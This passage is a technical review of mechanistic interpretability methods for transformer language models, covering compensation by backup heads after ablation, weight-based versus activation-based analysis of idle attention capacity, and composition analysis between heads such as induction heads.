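| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |

Moving the name movers from their normal outputs to the neutral midpoint raises the contribution of head 10.7, a negative name mover, by about 0.89 logits. This is more than twice the rise for the other six heads combined, so much of the apparent repair on this task comes from a negative head's contribution becoming less negative. Two other backups, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no clear response. The remaining negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response, which became straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled 10.7.

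A similar pattern appeared in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Of the 81 later directions tested, 52 worked against these neurons and 16 worked with them. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked. This need not conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because deleting an output shortens the residual stream, while swapping it for its partner may not.

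The evidence for a gradual response is good, but the evidence for an exactly linear one is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at three doses and tested it at doses in between. On the true-or-false task, joining neighbouring measurements predicted the held-out points better than the line did. They acknowledge that some components elsewhere may stay inactive until an ablation. A backup that responds gradually still acts as a backup in practice, since the drop understates what the name movers do.

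The doses also show why different ablations give different results. Suppose a component has an activation of 3 on one prompt and 1 on its partner. The midpoint is 2, so setting the activation to zero corresponds to a dose of −2, past the partner's value. Zero ablation has therefore pushed the component further towards the opposite answer instead of removing its information. Mean ablation of the name movers puts them near the neutral midpoint for the typical pair, but for 40% of pairs it puts head 9.6 outside the range between its values on the two prompts.

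Mechanistic Validity's *G — How to Handle Instrument Disagreement* recommends trusting resample ablation when it conflicts with mean ablation. But according to Ahmad and colleagues, resampling is not neutral either. A replacement from a similar prompt with the same answer changes almost nothing, while one from a similar prompt with the opposite answer reverses the component's signal.

### Anticipating the response from the weights

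Ahmad and colleagues also tried to predict the slopes from the weights. For each later head they computed

‖W_O^T W_QK‖ / (‖W_O‖ ‖W_QK‖),

where W_O comes from the name movers, W_QK comes from the later head, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if the name movers write along directions that strongly affect the later head's queries.

Across the ten heads, this score had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the absolute value of the slope. Similar scores for keys and values had weak negative correlations of about −0.25. The difference makes sense because the name movers write at the last token, where later heads form the queries that determine where they attend.

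The score therefore predicts which heads respond most, at least in this small sample, but it cannot show whether a head opposes or reinforces the name movers. In the four larger models, where the correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.82, a related score predicted each direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the direction's slope, so it may measure general influence more than a tendency to compensate.

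### The immunity argument

Weight measurements avoid the confound of compensation for a simple reason:

1. A weight statistic, such as the singular values of W_OV or the effective rank of W_QK, is a function of the parameters alone.
2. An ablation replaces activations during a run and leaves the parameters unchanged.
3. Compensation in the same run also consists only of changes in activations. Later heads attend to other positions or read different vectors, neurons respond less, and the normalisation divisor shrinks.
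4. The statistic therefore has the same value before and after the ablation, however much the model compensates.

In the two-head example, B's contribution rises from 0.5 to 2.2 because its attention pattern or its inputs change. B's W_OV matrix stays the same, so any measurement of that matrix does too.

The argument is valid, but it covers only statistics that satisfy the first premise. Wang and colleagues' test for name copying does not fully satisfy it, because the test uses residual stream vectors from just after the first MLP. Ablating head 9.6 would not affect these vectors, but ablating a head in layer 0 would. A ranking of modes by their effect on real text does not satisfy the premise at all. The second premise does not always hold either, because some researchers ablate by editing the weights, as Millidge and Black did when they subtracted single modes. This changes measurements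 of the edited matrix but not of any other.

Because compensation doesn't affect weight measurements, they are useful when several heads can do the same job. Ablating the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 144 tests, but removing a head with a good backup may have no effect unless the backup is removed too. Testing every pair takes 10,296 ablations, and testing every group of three takes 487,344. A search of the OV circuits can find all the heads that can copy names without testing combinations, which helps explain how Elhelo and Geva found so many that earlier work had missed.

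### Limits of the argument

The argument covers compensation within a single run of the model, but not retraining. If someone removes a head and then trains the model further, the other heads' weights can change, along with their singular values and ranks. Compensation may also have shaped the weights during the original training. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training steps occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

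Weight measurements also cannot show which of two redundant heads contributes more. If A and B had identical OV circuits, every measurement of those circuits would be the same for both, even though A supplies 2.0 logits and B supplies 0.5 on this text. Their QK circuits might differ, but where each head attends also depends on the residual stream.

A weight measurement's immunity to compensation also doesn't show how important a component is. The measurement stays the same whether the model compensates or fails completely. It would have the same value for a head the model needs on every text and for one whose capacity is idle. The correlation Ahmad and colleagues found is evidence about how components influence one another only because they checked it against interventions.

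### When the two approaches pick different components

Mechanistic Validity describes a case in GPT-2 small where a weight-based method and an attribution-based method selected almost entirely different components for subject–verb agreement. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2*, illustrates the task with "Alice", which takes "walks", and "Alice and Bob", which takes "walk".

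Mechanistic Validity's *B09 — Weight Classifier* describes the weight-based method, a classifier that predicts whether a head belongs to the circuit for a task. Its features include the effective ranks of the head's W_QK and W_OV, the size of W_OV, the ratio of the two largest singular values, and the head's alignment with a reference head.

The other method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate how replacing the information passed between two components would change the output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) counts 32,491 such connections in GPT-2 small, so testing each one separately would take a lot of computation.

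Mechanistic Validity found close to zero overlap between the two selections, measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components in both selections divided by the number in at least one. This is a preliminary result from a project site, and the published report still has placeholders for the component lists and exact overlap. It is hard to know how surprising the result is without the size of the selections, because two methods that each picked 10 of the model's 144 heads at random would have no head in common almost half the time.

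The site offers three explanations and proposes two tests to decide between them. The first, activation patching, replaces a component's activations with those from another prompt and measures the effect on the output. The second, a swap test, exchanges only a learned direction between two prompts and checks whether the answer changes as expected.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
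|---|---|
| The classifier picked heads that look suitable but play no part in the task | Its components do no better than random directions in the swap test, while those from attribution patching do much better |
| Attribution patching missed components with small gradients | Patching the classifier's components has a large effect |
| Both methods found real but different groups | The classifier's components do well in the swap test but have little effect when patched, and those from attribution patching show the reverse |

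Mechanistic Validity has planned the swap test and calls the question "Underdetermined" for now.

The classifier may be at fault, even if the weights contain the relevant information. Apart from alignment with a reference head, the features that Mechanistic Validity lists do not depend on the task, so a head has the same effective ranks whether the model is predicting a verb or a name. The classifier is also trained on circuits that researchers found with activation-based methods, so it is not fully independent of the approach it is meant to check.

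Two good selections can also have low overlap. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for different sets of connections that could each solve the task with two names. They found one set of 1,158 connections and another of 1,289, each of which reached 100% accuracy with all other connections set to zero. The sets shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their union. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that the model has many valid mechanisms for one task. However, their search penalised overlap, and a set that works on its own may not be what the intact model uses.

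Compensation could also explain why attribution patching and the classifier disagree. If later components compensate when a head's output is replaced, the model's output changes little, so attribution patching may rank the head's connections low even though the classifier selects it. Activation patching has the same weakness, so a small effect in the proposed test would not prove that the classifier's heads are inactive. A fairer test would also measure each head's direct effect in the intact model and patch the selected heads together as well as one at a time.

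## Why weights alone cannot separate used from idle capacity

### One matrix and two kinds of text

Suppose an attention head works in a residual stream of only two dimensions and has W_QK = diag(10, 1). Its strong mode multiplies the first coordinates of two tokens together and adds ten times the result to their score. Its weak mode adds the product of the second coordinates. The vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings A = (1, 1), B = (1, −1) and C = (−1, 1). Leaving out normalisation and the usual scaling, token A distributes its attention over a two-token text as follows:

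| Text | Modes in place | Scores from A | Attention from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both | 11 and 9 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| A and B | Weak only | 1 and −1 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| A and B | Strong only | 10 and 10 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| A and C | Both | 11 and −9 | 1.00 and 0.00 |
| A and C | Weak only | 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| A and C | Strong only | 10 and −10 | 1.00 and 0.00 |

On texts made up of A and B, the strong mode is idle. Every first coordinate is 1, so the mode adds 10 to every score, and the softmax cancels this constant. Although the strong mode holds 99% of the squared strength of W_QK, removing it does not change the attention pattern. Removing the weak mode does, because A and B then receive the same score. On texts made up of A and C, the strong mode is used and the weak mode is idle.

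W_QK is the same matrix in both cases, with the same singular values, singular vectors and effective rank. Any procedure that takes only the weights as input, however elaborate, must therefore classify the strong mode the same way in both cases. Classifying it as used is wrong for texts of A and B, and classifying it as idle is wrong for texts of A and C.

The embeddings and the earlier layers determine which vectors can reach the head, so examining the whole model narrows the possibilities. It still can't separate used from idle capacity, because the weights don't record which texts the model will process. In the example, the embeddings of all three tokens don't change either, and only the texts differ.

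A better objection is that training leaves traces of its texts in the weights. Suppose a model trains only on texts of A and B. The strength of the strong mode would not affect the loss, so weight decay would shrink it unopposed. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, W_Q and W_K would each keep about 5% of their size along this direction after 100,000 steps. The mode's strength is the product of the two, so it would fall to about 0.25% of its original value. A strong mode in a trained model is therefore some evidence that the model used it on its training texts.

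How much evidence the weights give about used capacity depends on how the model was trained. Han and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models that worked well with about half the QK rank that the usual weight decay leaves, so ordinary training may preserve directions a model could do without. The traces that training texts leave in the weights also give little evidence about which capacity the model uses on other texts, such as those of a specialised application.

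### How capacity comes to lie idle

The softmax cancels a mode's contribution to the attention scores whenever the attended tokens all have the same component along its key direction v_k, no matter how much the attending tokens differ along its query direction u_k.

Some directions may receive no input. If every vector that reaches a head is at right angles to v_k, the mode contributes zero, whatever its strength. Exactly zero input is probably uncommon over a large collection of texts. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) collected 10 million residual stream vectors and 10 million attention output vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The residual stream had an effective rank of around 90% of its dimensions, which leaves few directions with no input. The attention output had an effective rank of only about 60%.

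A head can also stop moving content. In many heads, most tokens attend mainly to the first token of the text, a pattern called an attention sink, and that token's value vector is close to zero. The head then writes almost nothing, so the modes of its W_OV matrix have almost no effect.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reproduced this in a transformer with one layer and one head. Guo and colleagues generated texts in which three common characters act as triggers. After a trigger, the next character repeats the one before the trigger. After any other character, the next one follows fixed probabilities, which the MLP can learn by itself. The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and mainly to the start of the text at all other characters. The same weights could thus be in use at one position and idle at the next. In Llama 2 7B, Guo and colleagues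 found that head 16.25 is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia articles.

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of recognising inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and for every question set the outputs of the apparently inactive heads to zero. On average, they could zero out more than 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. In most models, the best sign of an inactive head was a small average output compared with other heads in its layer. Looking only for attention to the first token missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average.

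The selection of heads changed from question to question, so the result does not mean that one could permanently delete 12% of the heads. It may also overstate how many heads were inactive, because other components could have compensated for the loss and a multiple-choice score misses changes too small to alter an answer.

A head with a large output may still change nothing if no later component reads what it writes. In GPT-2, for example, normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so it completely removes a vector whose 768 coordinates are all equal before any later layer or the unembedding can read it. A mode of W_OV that writes along this direction is therefore idle on every text. Other outputs are harder to classify as idle, because later components may read them weakly, or one component may respond to them while another cancels the response.

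### What the weights can rule out

An analyst can establish without running the model that GPT-2 ignores vectors with equal coordinates, because this holds for every input. The same goes for any computation the weights make impossible. If the third row and third column of W_QK are all zeros, the head cannot use the third coordinate of the residual stream to decide where to attend, on any text. Mechanistic Validity accordingly calls capacity "necessary but not sufficient for function".

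If a component's weights cannot perform a computation, that excludes only a direct contribution from the component. The same guide goes too far in claiming that it rules the component out of the circuit, whatever activation-based methods suggest. In the task with two names, Wang and colleagues found S-Inhibition Heads, which make the name movers attend less to the repeated name. A head can do this without being able to write the correct name to the output. Excluding every head whose OV circuit cannot write that name could therefore remove part of the mechanism.

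We can also use the weights to bound how much a weak mode matters. If we ignore biases and fold the learned scale into W_QK, a normalised vector in GPT-2 small has a length of at most √768, so a mode of strength σ can raise or lower a score by at most σ × 768 / 8 = 96σ. If σ is 0.0001, the mode changes no score by more than 0.0096, and it changes the ratio between the attention paid to any two positions by less than 2%. Such a mode is nearly idle in this head's attention on all texts.

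Few modes in GPT-2 small are likely to qualify. Yamagiwa and colleagues confirmed numerically that the query, key, value and output matrices of every head have full rank, which is 64. Each W_QK therefore has 64 nonzero singular values, and in most heads even the smallest are a sizeable fraction of the average.

### The spectrum of the weights and the spectrum of attention

In *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Wonsuk Lee measured how much the capacity of QK circuits exceeds what appears in attention on actual text. Lee computed the singular values of W_QK from the weights for every head in five models, and for comparison ran the models on 256-token passages from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, Adam Smith and the King James Bible.

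For each passage, the scores of a head form a 256 × 256 table, with one row for each attending token. Lee subtracted the mean from each row, which the softmax would cancel anyway, and computed the singular values of the remaining table. The figures below are the numbers of components that hold 90% and 99% of the squared strength in the median head:

| Model | Head dimension | 90%: weights | 90%: scores on text | 99%: weights | 99%: scores on text |
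|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 49 | 2 | 61 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64 | 38 | 8 | 54 | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 128 | 75 | 11 | 107 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 128 | 70 | 11 | 104 | 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 128 | 66 | 10 | 102 | 38 |

Reaching 90% takes 38 to 75 components for the weights and 2 to 11 for the scores. A QK circuit made from random matrices with the shapes used in GPT-2 small would take about 51. The score counts varied little between the five passages. The weight spectrum provides almost no evidence that two components could account for 90% of the variation in a head's scores.

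Lee concludes that the concentration comes from the data, not the weights. Model compression researchers had already noticed something similar. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) credits Yu and Wu with showing in 2023 that transformer activations have a stronger low-rank structure than the weights. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) confirms the pattern in more recent language models and warns that directly truncating the SVD of the weights causes large errors.

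How far attention matrices can be compressed also depends on the type of data. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) proves that low-rank inputs allow low-rank attention matrices, while high-rank inputs, which are typical of text, lead to matrices that are hard to compress. It used this result to reduce the memory use of Chronos, a time-series forecasting model, by 81.4% with no loss of accuracy.

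Lee's table does not show that GPT-2 small could do without most of its QK modes. A head might use one direction on legal texts, another on recipes and a third on poetry. Its scores would then have rank one on each text, even though it needs all three directions. Lee favours this interpretation and writes that "Idle capacity is flexibility". The ranks alone can't confirm it, because two passages that each need ten components might need the same ten.

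Measurements that pool many texts give some evidence that far more directions are in use across texts than within one. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) stacked the query vectors and the key vectors that Qwen3-0.6B computed on a sample of varied texts. Both typically needed 50 to 60 of the 128 dimensions for 90% of the squared strength. The single-text figures come from a different model and describe scores rather than queries and keys, so one cannot simply subtract them from these.

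The components of the score table also differ from the modes of W_QK. Suppose W_QK = diag(2, 1) and each token i is t_i(1, 1). The score for tokens i and j is 3t_i t_j, so the table has rank one. Yet neither mode is idle, because the strong mode supplies two thirds of each score and the weak mode one third. Similarly, a head whose scores have an effective rank of 2 could be using all 64 of its modes.

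Discarding the remaining components of the score table also changes the attention patterns. Lee kept only the ten strongest components and recalculated the attention. The absolute differences from the original attention summed to between 0.31 and 0.46 per attending token, depending on the model. Moving attention from one position to another counts twice in this sum, so about 16–23% of the attention had moved. With 20 components, the sum was 0.18 to 0.29, and with 40 it was 0.05 to 0.14. For the worst-affected token in a passage, keeping ten components gave a sum of 0.90 to 1.31, so around half of its attention or more went to the wrong positions.

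These errors are large given that the ten components hold at least 90% of the squared strength and Lee chose them separately for each passage. The softmax is exponential, so a small error in one high score can shift a lot of attention. Lee does not establish how much the errors affect the model's predictions.

### Ranking modes by their activity on data

If the weights don't reveal which modes are in use, an obvious remedy is to combine them with a sample of inputs. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, give every mode of W_QK the score

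I_k = σ_k √(Var(u_k · x) Var(v_k · x)).

Each variance measures how much the tokens of a text differ along the direction, averaged over a set of calibration texts. For the head with W_QK = diag(10, 1), on texts with equal numbers of A and B, the strong mode has I = 10 × √(0 × 0) = 0 and the weak mode has I = 1 × √(1 × 1) = 1. Ranking by I correctly puts the weak mode first, the reverse of the ranking by singular value.

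Sanyal and colleagues then keep the smallest set of modes that accounts for a chosen share of the total. They tested this on RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model that finds answers to questions in a passage. On a dataset of news articles, the unmodified model scored 70.81 out of 100 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answers. When they discarded modes accounting for 30% of the total importance in layers 4 to 7, F1 fell to 59.77. Ranking modes by singular value alone, with the same 30% threshold, gave an F1 of 20.73, even though it kept about ten more modes per head.

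On SQuAD 2.0, another question-answering dataset, Sanyal and colleagues kept an average of 29 of the 64 modes in each head of layers 8 to 11, and F1 fell only from 83.01 to 82.85. More than half of the rank in those heads was therefore close to idle for this task. Applying the same threshold to layers 4 to 7 reduced F1 to 52.23, so low data-based importance did not make modes safe to remove in every layer.

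Sanyal and colleagues present their method as a way to predict which layers tolerate such cuts, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for ranking modes within a layer. In ViT-B, an image classifier, they flagged layers 6 to 8 as the most redundant. Yet applying the same threshold to layers 0 to 2 removed enough modes to save more than three times as much computation. Accuracy was slightly higher when they cut layers 6 to 8, so they seem to have chosen those layers partly because of the task results.

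The score also misses some modes that affect attention, because it treats queries and keys alike. Sanyal and colleagues justify multiplying the two variances by noting, correctly, that a mode has no effect if all the keys have the same component along it. But a mode can have a large effect when all the queries have the same component. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) has only one mode, with σ = 1, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, whose query components are both 1 and whose key components are 1 for A and −1 for B. Each token then gives A 0.88 of its attention and B 0.12, whereas without the mode each would get 0.50. The mode still has I = 0, because the variance of the queries is zero.

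Such modes exist in trained models. In the small transformers that find the largest of four numbers, the dominant QK mode has nearly constant queries, and its keys alone make the head attend to larger numbers. Attention sinks may be another case, since Guo and colleagues found that different tokens give the first token almost identical scores. A mode that produces a sink could have a low I, and removing it might make the head attend to content it would otherwise ignore.

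Replacing the query variance with the average of (u_k · x)² fixes this. If every token can attend to every other, the square of the revised score is the average squared change that the mode makes to the attention scores after subtracting each row's mean. The revised score is still zero for a mode with constant keys, but it equals 1 in the example with constant queries.

With rotary position embeddings, when all tokens have the same value along a mode, the mode's contribution depends on the distance between two positions, so the softmax no longer cancels it. Sanyal and colleagues note that the mode then makes attention favor certain distances, regardless of which tokens are there. In Llama 2 7B, they removed low-scoring modes from layers 8 to 11, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 5.47 to 5.58. Doing the same in layers 4 to 7 raised it to 8.11.

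### Learning which directions a task needs

Scores for individual modes can't show the effect of removing many modes together. *Beyond Components*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, instead searches for a small set of modes that reproduces the behaviour of GPT-2 small on a task. It decomposes the QK and OV matrices of every head and the two matrices of every MLP, with biases included. It then assigns each mode a mask, a number between 0 and 1, and uses gradient descent to jointly minimise the difference between the masked and original models' predictions and the sum of the masks. The sum penalises every mode kept.

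The three tasks were choosing the correct name in the sentences with two names, completing "from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year, and choosing "he" or "she" to fit a name.

| Task | Modes removed | Accuracy: masked model | Accuracy: full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 91.3% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 95.2% | – | – | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

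The retained modes came closer to the original predictions than equally simple selections made by singular value or at random, but they were far from a perfect replacement. In the year task, exact match was only 0.33, although many years count as correct completions.

A mode's size and a readable token list are poor guides to whether a task uses it. The strongest OV mode of head 11.7 has a singular value of 22.07, and its token list contains "herself", "her" and "She". In the pronoun task, its mask fell to about 0.00001. The input component along this mode averaged 0.755 for prompts that call for "he" and 0.774 for prompts that call for "she", so it carried almost no information about the answer. The strongest mode of head 10.9 has a similar token list and a singular value of only 9.15, but its input averaged −0.273 for "he" and 0.652 for "she", and its mask stayed at 1.

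Removing a mode whose mask is near zero could still change the model's prediction. For OV and MLP matrices, *Beyond Components* replaces the masked part of a mode's input with the input from an altered prompt that has a different answer. Head 11.7's strongest mode writes about 17 units along its output direction for either pronoun, so the replacement hardly changes the mode's contribution. Setting that contribution to zero would be a much larger intervention and might affect the prediction. The model may use the mode's constant output even though it doesn't help choose between "he" and "she".

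The penalty on masks can also remove modes that duplicate one another. In the year task, several modes in the QK circuit of head 9.1 favour the same year token. Mode 31 gives that token its highest score in every prompt, mode 3 in 99.8% of them and mode 26 in 90.9%. Modes 31 and 3 kept masks of 1, while the mask of mode 26 fell to about 0.00003. Mode 26 responds to the relevant token, but the masked model can do the task without it. Learned masks therefore identify a set of modes that is enough for a task, which may be smaller than the set the full model uses.

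Masks alone are also limited evidence that the retained modes cause the behaviour, so *Beyond Components* intervened on the pronoun modes by replacing their inputs with the average for the opposite pronoun. At normal strength, this changed 83.5% of the "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the strength raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and at five times the normal strength all predictions changed in both directions. The modes can change the choice of pronoun, but at normal strength they do not account for most "she" predictions.

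### Rare inputs

All these methods depend on the inputs that researchers choose. Someone who tested head 16.25 of Llama 2 7B only on Wikipedia would correctly describe it as idle on that distribution, but deleting the head from a model that also writes code would be a mistake.

Larger samples help, but they cannot rule out rare uses. If a model does not use a direction on any of 10,000 randomly chosen texts, one can be about 95% confident that it uses the direction on fewer than 3 in 10,000 texts. A service that processes ten million texts a day could still encounter up to 3,000 texts that use it. The calculation also assumes that the test texts come from the same distribution as the service's texts, which is often untrue.

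Averaging over texts makes rare use even harder to see. Suppose the queries and keys along a mode each have a variance of 1 in one text out of a thousand, and zero in the rest. Averaged over the texts, both variances are 0.001, so in the score used by Sanyal and colleagues the mode has I = σ/1,000. Another mode of the same strength would get the same score if its queries and keys each had a standard deviation of about 0.03 in every text. The first mode might determine where the head attends in the rare text, while the second might never make a noticeable difference. Recording each mode's largest effect on any text, as well as its average, would distinguish the two if the sample contains the rare text.

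Sanyal and colleagues found that the calibration texts hardly affected their results. In one smaller model, calibrating with 1, 16, 64 or 256 texts gave the same F1. When they chose modes using SQuAD 2.0 and tested on the news dataset, removing modes from the last four layers of RoBERTa-base reduced F1 only from 57.95 to 56.25. These tests show that a few examples are enough to find the modes that question answering commonly uses. But they cannot reveal modes that matter only in unusual texts, because such texts would have little influence on either the calibration or the average F1.

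An analyst can use the weights to look for texts on which a mode affects the prediction, by searching a large collection for tokens whose vectors point strongly along the mode's input direction. If removing the mode changes the prediction on even one text, the mode is sometimes used. If the search finds no such text, the mode may still be used on others, unless the weights keep its effect negligible on every possible input.

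## Tracing which heads can feed which: composition analysis

A head that can copy names affects the model's predictions only if something later reads what it writes. Composition analysis uses the weights to find which heads can read the output of which earlier heads. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and an analyst can score all of them without running the model.

### Queries, keys and values

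A later head reads the residual stream in three ways, so Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition. In Q-composition, the earlier head changes the vector at the attending position, which affects where the later head attends. In K-composition, the earlier head changes the vector at a position the later head might attend to. In V-composition, the earlier head changes the content the later head moves.

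Leaving out normalisation, the earlier head adds W_OV y to the stream, where y is the attention-weighted average of the vectors it read. Let a prime mark the matrices of the later head. Its score for positions i and j is x_i^T W′_QK x_j, divided by 8. Replacing x_i with W_OV y gives the earlier head's contribution through the queries, and replacing x_j gives its contribution through the keys. Each kind of composition therefore has its own matrix product, and Elhage and colleagues compare the size of that product with the sizes of the two matrices in it:

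| Kind | Composition score |
|---|---|
| Q-composition | ‖W′_QK^T W_OV‖ / (‖W′_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖) |
| K-composition | ‖W′_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W′_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖) |
| V-composition | ‖W′_OV W_OV‖ / (‖W′_OV‖ ‖W_OV‖) |

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of zero means the later head reads nothing that the earlier head writes.

In V-composition, the two heads behave like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its OV matrix is W′_OV W_OV, and its attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head moves information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues tested how much virtual heads mattered in a two-layer model without MLPs by fixing all the attention patterns and comparing the loss with and without their contributions. The difference was small,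 so they concentrated on composition through queries and keys.

### The induction head

An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Suppose the name "Dursley" is split into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text has used the name once. When "D" appears again, the head raises the logit of "urs". It does this with the help of a head in an earlier layer:

1. At the first "urs", a previous-token head attends to "D" and adds W_OV x_D to the stream. The vector at "urs" now carries information about the token before it.
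2. At the second "D", the induction head computes a query. Its score for the first "urs" includes the term x_D^T W′_QK W_OV x_D / 8, which is large if the product W′_QK W_OV matches a token with itself.
3. The induction head attends to the first "urs", and its OV circuit copies that token, which raises the logit of "urs".

The second step is K-composition. Without it, the head would compare "D" with the embedding of "urs", which contains no information about the preceding token.

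This explanation predicts mostly positive eigenvalues for two matrices: the induction head's OV table and W_E^T W′_QK W_OV W_E, which compares the current token with the token before each attended position. In the two-layer model, both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues for the induction heads. The heads' high K-composition scores did not guarantee this, because a large product can just as easily have negative eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still found the earlier copies, so they do not depend on which words usually follow one another.

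The original diagram of composition scores showed significant composition with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. Chris Olah later reported a bug in the code, which had reordered a product of matrices to save time. This preserves the eigenvalues but not the norm. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but more heads compose, and two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

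### What unrelated heads score

Two heads that have nothing to do with each other still get a positive score, because two 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream are almost never exactly at right angles. The modes of the two heads' matrices make the size of this effect easy to calculate. Let the writer have output directions u_l with strengths τ_l, and let the reader have input directions v_k with strengths σ_k. Then

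score² = Σ_k Σ_l σ_k² τ_l² (v_k · u_l)² / (Σ_k σ_k² · Σ_l τ_l²).

The squared score is a weighted average of the squared cosines for 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of directions. For two random directions in 768 dimensions, the squared cosine averages 1/768, so unrelated heads score about √(1/768) = 0.036, whatever their singular values. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of random matrices with the same shapes.

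Now suppose the heads share some directions exactly and are otherwise random. If all modes are equally strong, the expected scores are as follows:

| Directions shared | Sum of squared cosines | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.33 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 6.17 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 9.56 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 22.59 | 0.074 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.125 |

A single shared direction can carry a clear signal from one head to another, yet it raises the score by only 8%. That rise would stand out among random subspaces, whose scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.0004. Scores for trained heads vary much more, since many of these heads share common directions and their singular values are uneven. If the shared direction held half the squared strength of both matrices, the score would rise to about 0.5. The score can therefore be high because two strong modes happen to line up, while a useful channel between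 weak modes may barely change it.

### Channels of one or two directions

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found the full score too noisy to be useful in GPT-2 small, because pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They therefore decomposed one head's matrix and scored each mode separately against the other head's whole matrix.

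For a single writing mode with output direction u, the mode's strength cancels, and the Q-composition score becomes ‖W′_QK^T u‖ / ‖W′_QK‖. In the example with one shared direction, the mode that writes along it scores 0.125, while most of the other 63 score between 0.030 and 0.042. The channel that added 8% to the total therefore scores more than three times as high as a typical other mode. Scoring modes separately works best when the shared direction coincides with one of the writer's modes, because if the direction is spread over ten of them, none may stand out.

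Merullo and colleagues tested the method on the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name in sentences such as the one about Mary and John. In head 8.6, mode 2 (counting from zero) has a composition score with the queries of name mover 9.9 that is five standard deviations above the average for the other modes. The other three inhibition heads also have dominant modes. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, feeds the values of the inhibition heads mainly through two modes.

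They then set individual singular values to zero, ran the model, and measured the attention that head 9.9 pays to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the mode with the highest composition score from one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, except in head 7.3, where the effect was small. Keeping only the highest-scoring mode in each inhibition head lowered the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the mode with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04. For this task, a mode's composition score was a much better guide to its importance than its singular value.

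To test what the channel carries, Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of the chosen mode's output direction, using 100 sentences with the correct name first and 100 with it second. A multiple with one sign made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and the opposite sign made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. The signal therefore encodes the order of the names, not the names themselves. Modes from unrelated heads did not have this effect. Exchanging the signals between matched pairs of sentences removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name. However, the model chose the other name in only 35% of cases, so other parts of the model also contribute to the answer.

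The same channel helps with longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects followed by a shuffled list with one object missing, and asked for the missing object. Setting three inhibition modes according to the correct object's position raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. This confirms that the channel influences which object the model retrieves, but it does not make the model more capable, because the intervention requires knowing the answer. With about nine or ten objects, the regions corresponding to each position in the three-dimensional space defined by these modes became small and fragmented, which may be one reason the model does badly on long lists.

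Splitting the matrices did not help with the textbook case of K-composition, between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, where Merullo and colleagues found no outstanding mode. A plausible reason is that the inhibition channel only has to distinguish a few positions, whereas an induction head has to match any of thousands of tokens, which probably takes many directions. If so, no single mode would dominate, although the total overlap could still be large.

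### Measuring the total overlap

Yamagiwa and colleagues measure total overlap without giving extra weight to strong modes. They choose perpendicular unit vectors that span the writer's output subspace and do the same for the subspace the reader uses for its queries, keys or values. They then add up the squared cosines for every pair of vectors, one from each set. This sum, called the projection kernel, ranges from 0 to 64 and equals the number of shared dimensions if the remaining directions are at right angles. For random subspaces it averages 5.33, as in the table above, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

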